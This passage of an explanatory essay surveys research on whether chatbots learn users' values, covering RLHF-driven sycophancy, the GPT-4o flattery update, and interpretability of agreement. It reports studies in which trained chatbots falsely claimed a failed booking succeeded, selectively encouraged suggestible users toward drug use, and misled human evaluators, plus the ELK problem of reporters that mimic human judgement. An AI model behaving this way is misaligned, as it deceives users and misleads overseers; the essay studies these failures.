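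None of the four traits covers users' wants or interests, which would also be harder to probe. A probe can only learn a distinction that someone has already labelled. Researchers can easily label a conversation as coming from a pretend pensioner. But to train a probe for "what would benefit this user", they would first have to decide what benefits each user, which is the judgement they were hoping to find inside the model.

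Researchers would also have to distinguish a model's representation of what is good for the user from its representation of what the user will approve of. The two usually coincide. Someone who asks how to mend a tap will like the answer that stops the leak, so a probe trained on such cases could be tracking either. The test has to include cases where they differ, such as a smoker who asks whether a packet a week does any real harm and would be pleased to hear that it doesn't. If the model represents the two separately, changing its representation of approval should alter how reassuring its answer is, and changing its representation of the smoker's good should alter how much the answer helps him to stop.

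### Working out values from other values

A system that represents some of a person's values might be able to infer many more. De Font-Reaulx argues that people infer each other's values this way. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom. He doesn't need to know how the cousin has behaved towards scorpions, because a scorpion threatens things that almost everyone values, such as health.

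His claim is that values are linked by instrumental reasons, meaning that people value some things because they lead to others. A woman called Miriam values a flu vaccination because she values not having flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for this. The value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [expected value of x if o happens − expected value of x if it doesn't]

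The sum runs over the other outcomes x, and the expectations use the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth −0.8 − (−2) = 1.2 to her. If she believed she was already immune, vaccination would be worth 0 to her.

A machine that learns from behaviour might see Miriam get a flu vaccination, conclude that she finds vaccinations rewarding, and book her another every week. If it inferred that she wants protection from flu, it would expect her to want other kinds of protection, including ones that don't exist yet. An ordinary utility function can represent that she values both vaccination and protection from flu, but not that she values vaccination because it protects her from flu.

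The scorpion is an easy case, however, because none of the things the cousin cares about conflict. Suppose the commuter is offered a better job in a distant city, but her mother on the coast road depends on her visits. Say the job would add 5 through her career. If losing the visits would subtract 4, the offer is worth 1 and she'll want to go. If it would subtract 6, the offer is worth −1 and she'll want to stay. The links between her values are the same in both cases, so a forecaster who has all her reasons right still can't tell from those links which she'll want. Her past choices, such as driving 25 extra minutes to see her mother, give some hint of the weights, but inferring a weight from them requires an assumption about how well they reflect what she wants. The structure extends values that one already has, and it helps least where a person's deepest values compete.

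It also extends mistakes. De Font-Reaulx describes a man who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. The formula correctly gives smoking a positive value for him, since it uses his beliefs. With true beliefs, the same formula would give a negative value. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which value an assistant should serve. Choosing between them means choosing between a simple desire theory of well-being and an informed one.

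### Has GPT-4 already learned human values?

Language models seem to make inferences like the one about the scorpion, and they give sensible answers to a wide range of moral and practical questions. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, has argued at length with people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about whether this means that a hard problem has turned out to be easy. MIRI has warned about advanced AI since long before chatbots.

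MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a wish-granting machine. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from the building, and the machine moves her away whether or not she survives. His colleague Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. In both stories the instruction leaves out most of what the person cares about.

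*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) separates three things a developer might want: an AI that understands human values, a usable function that measures how good any outcome is, and an AI that cares about maximising that function. Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected advanced AI to manage the first. But he argues that MIRI also described the second as hard, quoting Soares's 2016 remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He says GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as an ordinary person, so developers could ask it, but he doesn't claim that it cares about the answers.

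MIRI's defenders replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about human values. Soares said that an AI would of course be able to read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value. Much of the dispute is therefore about what people said in 2008 or 2016. Barnett has quotations that support his account, and one later reviewer of the essay thought MIRI's defenders had been too slow to admit a change of mind. But three other objections matter more for whether human values are now easy to learn.

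Some readers replied that the two sides mean different things by "human values". Barnett means the judgements people give when asked. MIRI often means what people would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer, and a model's good answers to everyday questions are weak evidence about that. Barnett answers that Yudkowsky's parable needs only ordinary judgements, since nobody has to reflect for long to see that the mother should survive. That is a fair answer about the parable, but it doesn't help with the smoker or the commuter, whose ordinary judgements conflict.

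Another objection was that human-level moral judgement has always been available, because developers could ask a human. Barnett's proposal has an advantage over asking a human, because a program can consult a model millions of times at little cost. But heavy use brings a new risk. By Barnett's definition, the function must be safe to optimise, meaning that a powerful system could search for whatever scores highest without causing a disaster. GPT-4's good answers are mostly about the kinds of situations people discuss. A system searching for high scores would look for situations where the answers are wrong in its favour, much as the steering network in the two-squares game found the moments when a reward would go unnoticed.

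The third objection comes from the evidence on individuals. Broad values, such as keeping one's mother alive, are the easiest to learn from text because millions of people share them. But the best models of 2026 are still bad at forecasting what a particular person wants on matters where people differ.

A year later, Barnett called his original wording careless and restated the point more simply, saying that language models usually do what the user means, unlike the absurdly literal machines in old stories. This is right about chatbots in ordinary use, and it counts against a fear that many people held. But a model can follow someone's intentions perfectly and still do him no good, as when it tells the smoker where he can buy cigarettes at nine in the evening.

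## What do chatbots trained on approval learn about their users?

Suppose a smoker asks a chatbot whether a packet a week does any real harm and gets two answers. One explains that it does and offers help with stopping. The other tells him that a packet a week is modest and that he clearly has things under control. If he gives the second a thumbs-up and the developer trains the chatbot on such ratings, it will produce more answers like that one. But his rating only shows how he felt a few seconds after reading the answer, long before the cigarettes affect his health.

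Approval is a good guide to benefit when users can check an answer straight away, as with code that either runs or crashes, but a poor one when the consequences come later or the user would rather not hear the truth.

Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models tend to agree with whatever view a user expresses, and that larger models do so more. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found the same tendency in five chatbots and looked for its cause in the comparisons used for training. They estimated how well each of 23 features predicted which of two answers people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although people also favoured truthful answers.

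### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded answers that ChatGPT users gave a thumbs-up and penalized those they gave a thumbs-down. OpenAI trains on several such signals at once, including whether answers are correct and safe, so a new signal can dilute the others. The company believes the changes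 together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would show how much that data contributed. In the second account, OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

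Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict. OpenAI had therefore used approval both to train the model and to check it, and a check based on approval can't detect when people approve of the wrong things.

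### How training magnifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human feedback makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the best possible trained model follows an exact formula:

new probability of an answer = original probability × e^(βr) / Z

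Here r is the answer's reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. β now stands for how strongly the training favours high rewards, not how reliably a person chooses.

Suppose the original model gives the smoker a reassuring answer 30% of the time. Reassuring answers have a reward of 1, all others 0.5, and β is 2. The reassuring answers then have a total weight of 0.3 × e², or about 2.22, and the others 0.7 × e, or about 1.90. Dividing 2.22 by the sum of the two shows that the trained model reassures him 54% of the time. With β at 4, it would do so 76% of the time. If the rewards were swapped, training with β at 2 would reduce reassurance to 14%.

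Under the usual rule for turning comparisons into rewards, a lead of 0.5 in reward means that raters choose the reassuring answer only about 62% of the time. A modest preference among raters can therefore cause a large change in the model's behaviour.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. The change in how often the model agrees equals the covariance between agreeing and e^(βr) under the original model, divided by Z. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than other answers. When training changes the model only slightly, this amounts to agreeing answers having a higher average reward.

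When training favours high-scoring answers more strongly, average rewards can mislead. Suppose one in twenty of the reassuring answers is so charming that it scores 3, while the rest score 0 and every honest answer scores 0.5. The reassuring answers average only 0.15, so a developer who compared only average rewards would expect training to make the model more honest. Training with β at 0.5 reduces the share of reassuring answers from 30% to 28%, but training with β at 2 raises it to 77%, nearly all of it from the charming ones.

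The effect of the training also depends on the original model. If that model reassured the smoker only 1% of the time, the rewards in the main example would raise that to less than 3%. This kind of training has the most effect where the original model was about equally likely to give either answer.

According to the theory, the bias in the rewards comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest two possible motives. Raters may prefer an answer that seems kind to the user, even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. The second motive should be strongest when users rate answers to their own questions, as they do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down in ChatGPT. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by other people, but they haven't tested this.

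One study tested whether real reward models favour agreement. It used factual questions with known answers, adding either a user's mistaken suggestion or a user's objection to the model's first answer. For each question, it generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

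They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model scored agreement above correction, and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The reward models scored the correction higher on most questions, so training on them would often make a chatbot more truthful. But agreement scored higher on a large minority, and a mistaken user usually can't tell whether their question is one of these.

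One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the smoker's case, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the advantage and returns the model to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. But to apply it, the developer needs to know which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them, and approval ratings don't provide that information. The penalty also doesn't reduce the original 30%.

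### Do raters really prefer flattery?

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always sycophantic. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where an answer endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They examined three datasets in which people compared answers. For HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, paid workers chose the more helpful of two answers. Chatbot Arena records votes by members of the public, and Community Alignment gathers choices from people in five countries to study how values differ.

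A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In the remaining pairs, both answers received the same grade. The table shows this gap for all three collections and for some kinds of claim.

| What the user claimed | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
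|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid claims about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The gaps are modest, and often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that chatbots learn flattery because raters like it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used part of the same HH-RLHF data, so much of the preference for agreement it found may have been reasonable.

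Chatbot Arena is an important exception. Its voters favoured agreement most strongly when users made invalid moral or personal claims, of the kind someone might make after a quarrel. These voters had come to try out chatbots for themselves, so of the three groups they are probably the most like users who rate a chatbot's reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Raters who always prefer the correct answer could also produce a sycophantic chatbot. Suppose users are right nine times out of ten. The raters will then prefer agreement nine times out of ten. A reward model that can't detect when a user is wrong will learn to reward agreement in general, and a chatbot trained with it will learn to agree even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train any models on the comparisons. The theory by Shapira and colleagues doesn't cover it, because it assumes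 a reward model that has learned the raters' preferences perfectly.

Many developers now have a language model, rather than people, grade answers against written criteria, but this doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. The researchers trained a small model on each of 20 such sets of criteria, and on 20 opposite sets. The models trained to show the qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite sets. The researchers had picked these 20 qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and training on 20 randomly chosen qualities had mixed effects.

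### When the chatbot knows more about the user

Many chatbots now keep notes on their users and add them to each new conversation. These notes might improve the chatbot's advice, since a doctor who knows a patient's history can usually help more than a stranger can. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how such notes affect undeserved agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each designed to invite such agreement, and sent them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person.

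The profile increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Across the 14 models, the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, and placing it between the profile and the message weakened the profile's effect.

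One explanation is that a profile makes it easier to predict what someone would like to hear. If the smoker's profile records that he values his independence and hates lectures, the chatbot could use this to suggest a way of quitting that he can manage by himself, or to avoid the subject. The same facts help it to predict what he will approve of and to serve his interests. When the two conflict, training on approval rewards the chatbot for saying what he will approve of.

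Models also agreed more with people who seemed unwilling to be contradicted. When given no user profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who showed little openness to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who showed a lot.

The effect may have other explanations. A profile may make a user's claim seem more credible, as when a nurse says something about medicine, and the model may defer too much. Long personal conversations also increased inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when they came from a different person, so part of the effect may be a general shift towards a more sociable style. The study measured only one kind of failure, and the profiles might have improved the advice in other ways, such as by making it more relevant. The people in the study were also invented. Still, the results show that more information about users can make a chatbot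 serve them worse in at least one respect.

### Learning whom to mislead

A chatbot that can tell its users apart can also learn to treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. They repeatedly collected conversations and trained the chatbot to produce more responses like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down.

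Within a few rounds, the chatbot was doing things its earlier safety training had mostly prevented. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking system failed. Users couldn't see the failure for themselves and gave worse ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users were considering something harmful, such as trying smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this second setting is unrealistic.

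In the most important experiment, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% would reward encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and behave properly with everyone else. The researchers then gave the trained chatbot two conversations that differed only in how the user's character was described. It encouraged the suggestible user and gave the independent one appropriate advice. So it was using information about how easily a user could be influenced, though nobody had trained it specifically to detect this.

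Suppose 98 of every 100 users reward honesty and 2 reward encouragement. A chatbot that can't tell them apart does best by being honest with everyone, which gets 98 thumbs-up. If it can tell them apart, it can get all 100 by encouraging those two and being honest with the rest. Misleading a few users therefore increases approval only when the chatbot has information about which users they are. In the formula used by Shapira and colleagues, the reweighting is also separate for each prompt, and a prompt includes everything the user has said about himself.

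Standard tests for sycophancy showed no difference between this chatbot and the original, which is unsurprising because they rarely include the kind of user who would trigger the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of the trip. When Williams and colleagues had the therapist chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

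These results show that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit a susceptible minority, but they don't measure how large that minority is in real life, because the researchers designed the users' feedback. The model was also small by today's standards. Williams and colleagues argue that the danger is real as long as a few people reward harmful answers. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data gives some reason to think that they do, although it doesn't show that GPT-4o targeted particular users.

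### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) measured how often chatbots take a user's side and what happens when they do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on requests for advice and descriptions of harmful behaviour. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did.

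Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The comparison figure for people is 0%, but only because the researchers selected the posts that way. Individual forum members would sometimes have sided with the poster too.

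They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

After talking to the endorsing chatbot about their own conflicts, people rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When people wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain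 these effects.

People nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer who relied on those ratings would choose the endorsing version. People judged the conflict the same way whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral, and whether they were told it came from a person or an AI. But the endorsement had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective.

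The experiments have two limits. First, they compared endorsement with criticism and included no neutral reply, so criticism may have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as endorsement. Second, nobody knew who was in the wrong in the real conflicts. Repairing a friendship is usually good for both people, but someone whose partner bullies her might be better off not apologising. The results are clearest as evidence about judgement, because the endorsing chatbot took people's side whether or not they deserved it.

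### How much agreement is right?

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with people in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Meng accepts that training on users' preferences predictably leads to sycophancy. But in passages quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng points out that people flatter each other too, and that highly rated online comments may not reflect how they talk face to face. Meng adds that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use, so fewer people would adopt it.

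In their published response, Cheng and colleagues agree that the right comparison depends on the chatbot's role. People expect more support from a friend than from an impartial adviser, and users often treat one chatbot as adviser, editor and assistant at once. Because many users see AI as neutral and objective, the researchers compared chatbots with people who had no stake in the conflict. They got similar results with paid online workers instead of forum members. They have no data on how close friends would have answered, and say it remains open whether that comparison would make chatbots look better or worse.

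Meng's objection bears on how sycophantic the chatbots seem, but not on how the endorsing replies affected people in the experiments. The point about empathy is also weaker than it looks, because a chatbot can be warm without endorsing what someone did. Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and endorsement separately, and the endorsement, not the warmth, changed people's judgements.

The effects of agreement are easier to judge when a question has a correct answer. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot gave another example. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by 2" might get 8-10-12, which can't show her that she is wrong because it fits both her guess and the true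 rule.

Only 5.9% of people found the rule with an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, compared with 29.5% of those whose chatbot gave random examples of even numbers. The ordinary version also increased people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. Batista and Griffiths show that this could happen even to a perfectly logical person who wrongly assumed that the examples were random, because she would count each one as support for her guess when the chatbot had chosen it to fit.

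A chatbot instructed to be enthusiastic and praise people's thinking did less harm, with 11.8% of people finding the rule. So the choice of examples seems to matter more than compliments. Choosing examples that fit a person's guess may not be flattery, since it is a natural way to continue the game, but people still learned less and felt more certain.

### Ratings at the time and regrets later

Laboratory studies can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They searched for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. Their standard is what each person deeply values, which is close to judging interests by reflective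 preference.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 severe cases a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. A version of Claude classified the conversations, and its ratings were within one level of human judges' ratings on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard.

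False beliefs arose mostly because the chatbot endorsed what users already thought, and less often because it made things up. In the worst cases, users believed they were being followed, and the chatbot told them the evidence confirmed it. Users usually asked for this confirmation and built on it. In other conversations, the chatbot wrote complete messages to users' partners or relatives, and the users sent them almost unchanged.

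Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is what we would expect if approval at the time is a poor guide to these users' interests, though people who rate conversations may not be typical, and some may sincerely want a chatbot to decide things for them. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

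Some users returned to the conversation after acting on what the chatbot told them. Those who had sent messages it had written often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Those who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, even after ending relationships or losing money. Each group had only roughly 50 cases in the summaries, and the researchers could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation.

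Asking people again after a few weeks would probably show that some of the messages were mistakes, because a partner's angry reply is hard to miss. Asking again would work less well for a man who still believes his neighbours are spying on him, since he would probably give the chatbot another thumbs-up.

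## Does a flattering model know what would serve the user better?

A chatbot that tells the smoker a packet a week is modest may lack the better answer because it learned too little about light smoking in training. Or it may have the better answer but give the pleasing one because people rated pleasing answers higher. "Having" an answer here means only that the model represents it, whether or not it is aware of it.

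The two explanations call for different fixes. If the model lacks the answer, a developer can teach it more about smoking. More medical training won't help if the model already has the answer, but the developer may be able to extract the answer from the model or train the model to give it.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers keep the facts the same and change what the model is told about the user's opinion.

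| Change | If the model lacks the better answer | If it has the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask neutrally, with no opinion | A mistake or a guess | The right answer |
| Say that someone else holds the opinion | About as much agreement | Less agreement |
| Undo the opinion's effect inside the model | No improvement | The right answer returns |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave multiple-choice exam questions to seven open language models, most with about 7 billion parameters. In one version, the user first said they believed a particular wrong answer was right. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). But these figures include questions the models got wrong even when the user stated no belief, so the models probably agreed in some cases because they didn't know the right answer.

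Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed that problem in a study of five reward models. They kept only the questions on which a model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it on 24% to 63% of these questions, so inability to identify the right answer can't explain those cases.

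A model that changes its answer to agree with a user isn't necessarily flattering them, since it can be reasonable to be swayed by someone's opinion when unsure of a fact. But in that case a professor's opinion should count for more than a beginner's. Wang and colleagues had users claim various levels of expertise, and this changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4% in any model. Agreement was 13.6% higher on average when users stated a belief as their own than when the prompt attributed it to someone else. That fits the idea that the models have a better answer and abandon it to agree with the user. The difference is small compared with the overall rate of agreement, though, so much of the effect doesn't depend on whose opinion it is.

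### Inside a flattering answer

A correct answer to the neutral question shows that a model can find the truth, but the model may still have agreed with the user's false claim without checking it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) calls this "blind agreement" and contrasts it with agreement in which the model detects the error but a later step in its computation overrides this.

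Wang and colleagues looked for the right answer inside Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They applied the model's final step after each layer to see which option it would have chosen had it stopped there. For the first ten layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out. When the prompt contained no opinion, the right answer pulled ahead in the later layers. When the user had suggested a wrong answer, that answer pulled ahead instead and was dominant from about layer 19.

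Wang and colleagues also observe that, with an opinion present, the model never came to prefer the right answer strongly. The opinion seems to have stopped that preference from forming. This is closer to blind agreement than to settling on the truth and then dropping it, which is what the paper's title suggests. On this evidence, the model has the better answer only in the sense that it would have reached it if no opinion had been given.

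They also copied the internal numbers at layer 32 from the neutral run into the run with the opinion, which cut agreement by 36%. Copying in the other direction raised agreement to 47%. This confirms that the late layers contain the model's choice. But layer 32 is the last layer, so the swap is close to pasting in a finished answer and reveals little about how the model reached it.

If a model agreed with users without checking their claims, its internal numbers should look the same whether it was agreeing that 18 − 12 is 5 or that it is 6. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, using simple arithmetic and factual questions that the models answered correctly when asked neutrally. They averaged a model's internal numbers over examples of a behaviour, then subtracted the average over examples without it. This gave them a direction much like those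 Chen and colleagues used to change a chatbot's estimate of its user's status.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. So the early layers represented agreement with the user, and later layers also represented whether that agreement was correct. Praise such as "You are brilliant" had a separate direction throughout, with a similarity below 0.2 to either kind of agreement.

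Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each direction to the model's internal numbers. Adding the one for false agreement made the model accept more false claims, with little effect on how often it accepted true ones or praised the user. Training a chatbot to praise users less may therefore leave its agreement with false beliefs unchanged. Without the added direction, the model almost never accepted a false claim in these easy tasks, so the experiment is better evidence that the model can distinguish agreeing with false claims from agreeing with true ones than that it does so when it flatters a user unprompted. However, the directions also stayed distinct in longer, more natural conversations.

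Pandey compared two situations in twelve open models from five companies. In one, a user stated a right or wrong belief. In the other, the model judged true or false statements with no user involved. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. For each situation, Pandey ranked the model's heads by how much their output differed between truth and falsehood. The two lists shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same, compared with about one expected by chance.

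Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy in judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control whether the model defers to the user, and that flattering models detect the error and agree anyway.

The evidence that these models carry a signal of the user's error is strong, but the evidence that they "agree anyway" is less secure. Gemma-2-2B corrected the user most of the time, so an average over all its conversations could show a clear error signal even if the signal were weak in the 28% where it agreed. The unchanged accuracy is also weaker evidence in some models than in others. Qwen3-8B scored 50% both before and after losing its shared heads, which is no better than guessing between true and false.

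### When deleting flattery makes it worse

When Pandey removed the "sycophancy direction" from models' internal numbers, the models agreed with false beliefs more often. Agreement rose from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in the larger Llama-3.3-70B.

The reason is probably that Pandey found the direction by subtracting the average for users with correct beliefs from the average for users with wrong ones. Those two sets of conversations differ mainly in whether the user is mistaken, so deleting the direction removes the signal that the user is wrong and makes the model more likely to agree.

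Fein and colleagues tried a similar deletion in reward models, where success would help every chatbot trained on the models' scores. It worked for simpler faults. For example, the reward models gave low scores to correct answers that began with "I'm not entirely sure", and removing one direction reduced this penalty. But they could not reduce the preference for users' wrong answers without also reducing the preference for users' right answers or causing other losses. They conclude that agreement with the user is hard to separate from signals the reward model needs.

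That seems to conflict with the clean separation that Vennemeyer and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the teams looked at different layers. Fein and colleagues worked on the final layer, and in Qwen3-30B the directions for true and false agreement began to realign after layer 30. A model might separate the two in its middle layers and partly merge them again by the end. Nobody has tested whether this happens in the reward models. Training on people's preferences may also separate the two less cleanly than training on text does.

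### The reporter and the diamond

To find an error signal, Pandey needed to know which statements were false. It is harder to extract a model's information when nobody can check it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with a vault that protects a diamond.

An AI system runs the doors and machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and forecasts what the security camera will show. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good. Suppose under one plan a thief takes the diamond and sticks a photograph of it in front of the lens. The forecast video shows a diamond, so people approve the plan. To forecast that video, the predictor has to carry information about the photograph, but the judges never receive that information.

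The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's numbers and reports it. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

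The translator and the simulator give the same answer in every case that people can judge correctly, so they get the same score. They differ only when the photograph is in front of the lens, where the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. Developers can't add such cases to the training data, because they would label them wrongly. If people are fooled in 10 of 1,000 training videos, the translator is marked wrong on those 10 and the simulator is marked right on all 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

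The human simulator predicts a person's judgement, while the translator tracks what that judgement is about. A program that predicts what a tired radiologist will say differs in the same way from one that finds the abnormality. The simulator already gets a perfect score for predicting people's judgements, so more training on that task can't turn it into the translator.

Training might still produce the translator, because the predictor already represents what is happening in the vault, and reading that off could be easier than imitating a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible, but want a method that works even if it is false. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the answers of a simulator that uses only the video should vary less. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a bad reporter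 could still earn this reward. It could use the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers would then vary a great deal without showing whether the diamond is still there.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives evidence that human approval does not always track correctness. It found that training with an imperfect reward taught language models to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong. To test whether the imperfect reward was the cause, the researchers also trained models on correctness itself, rewarding only right answers in a question-answering task and only code that passed every test in a programming task. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the question-answering task, the reward did not depend on how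 well the models explained their answers, and evaluators often marked those answers as "unsure".

People may therefore rate a system no higher for giving the better answer. But this doesn't show that the persuasive models had the right answers and hid them. Training could have strengthened whatever style of explanation persuaded people, whether or not the models had any internal signal that the answer was false.

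### Knowing without caring

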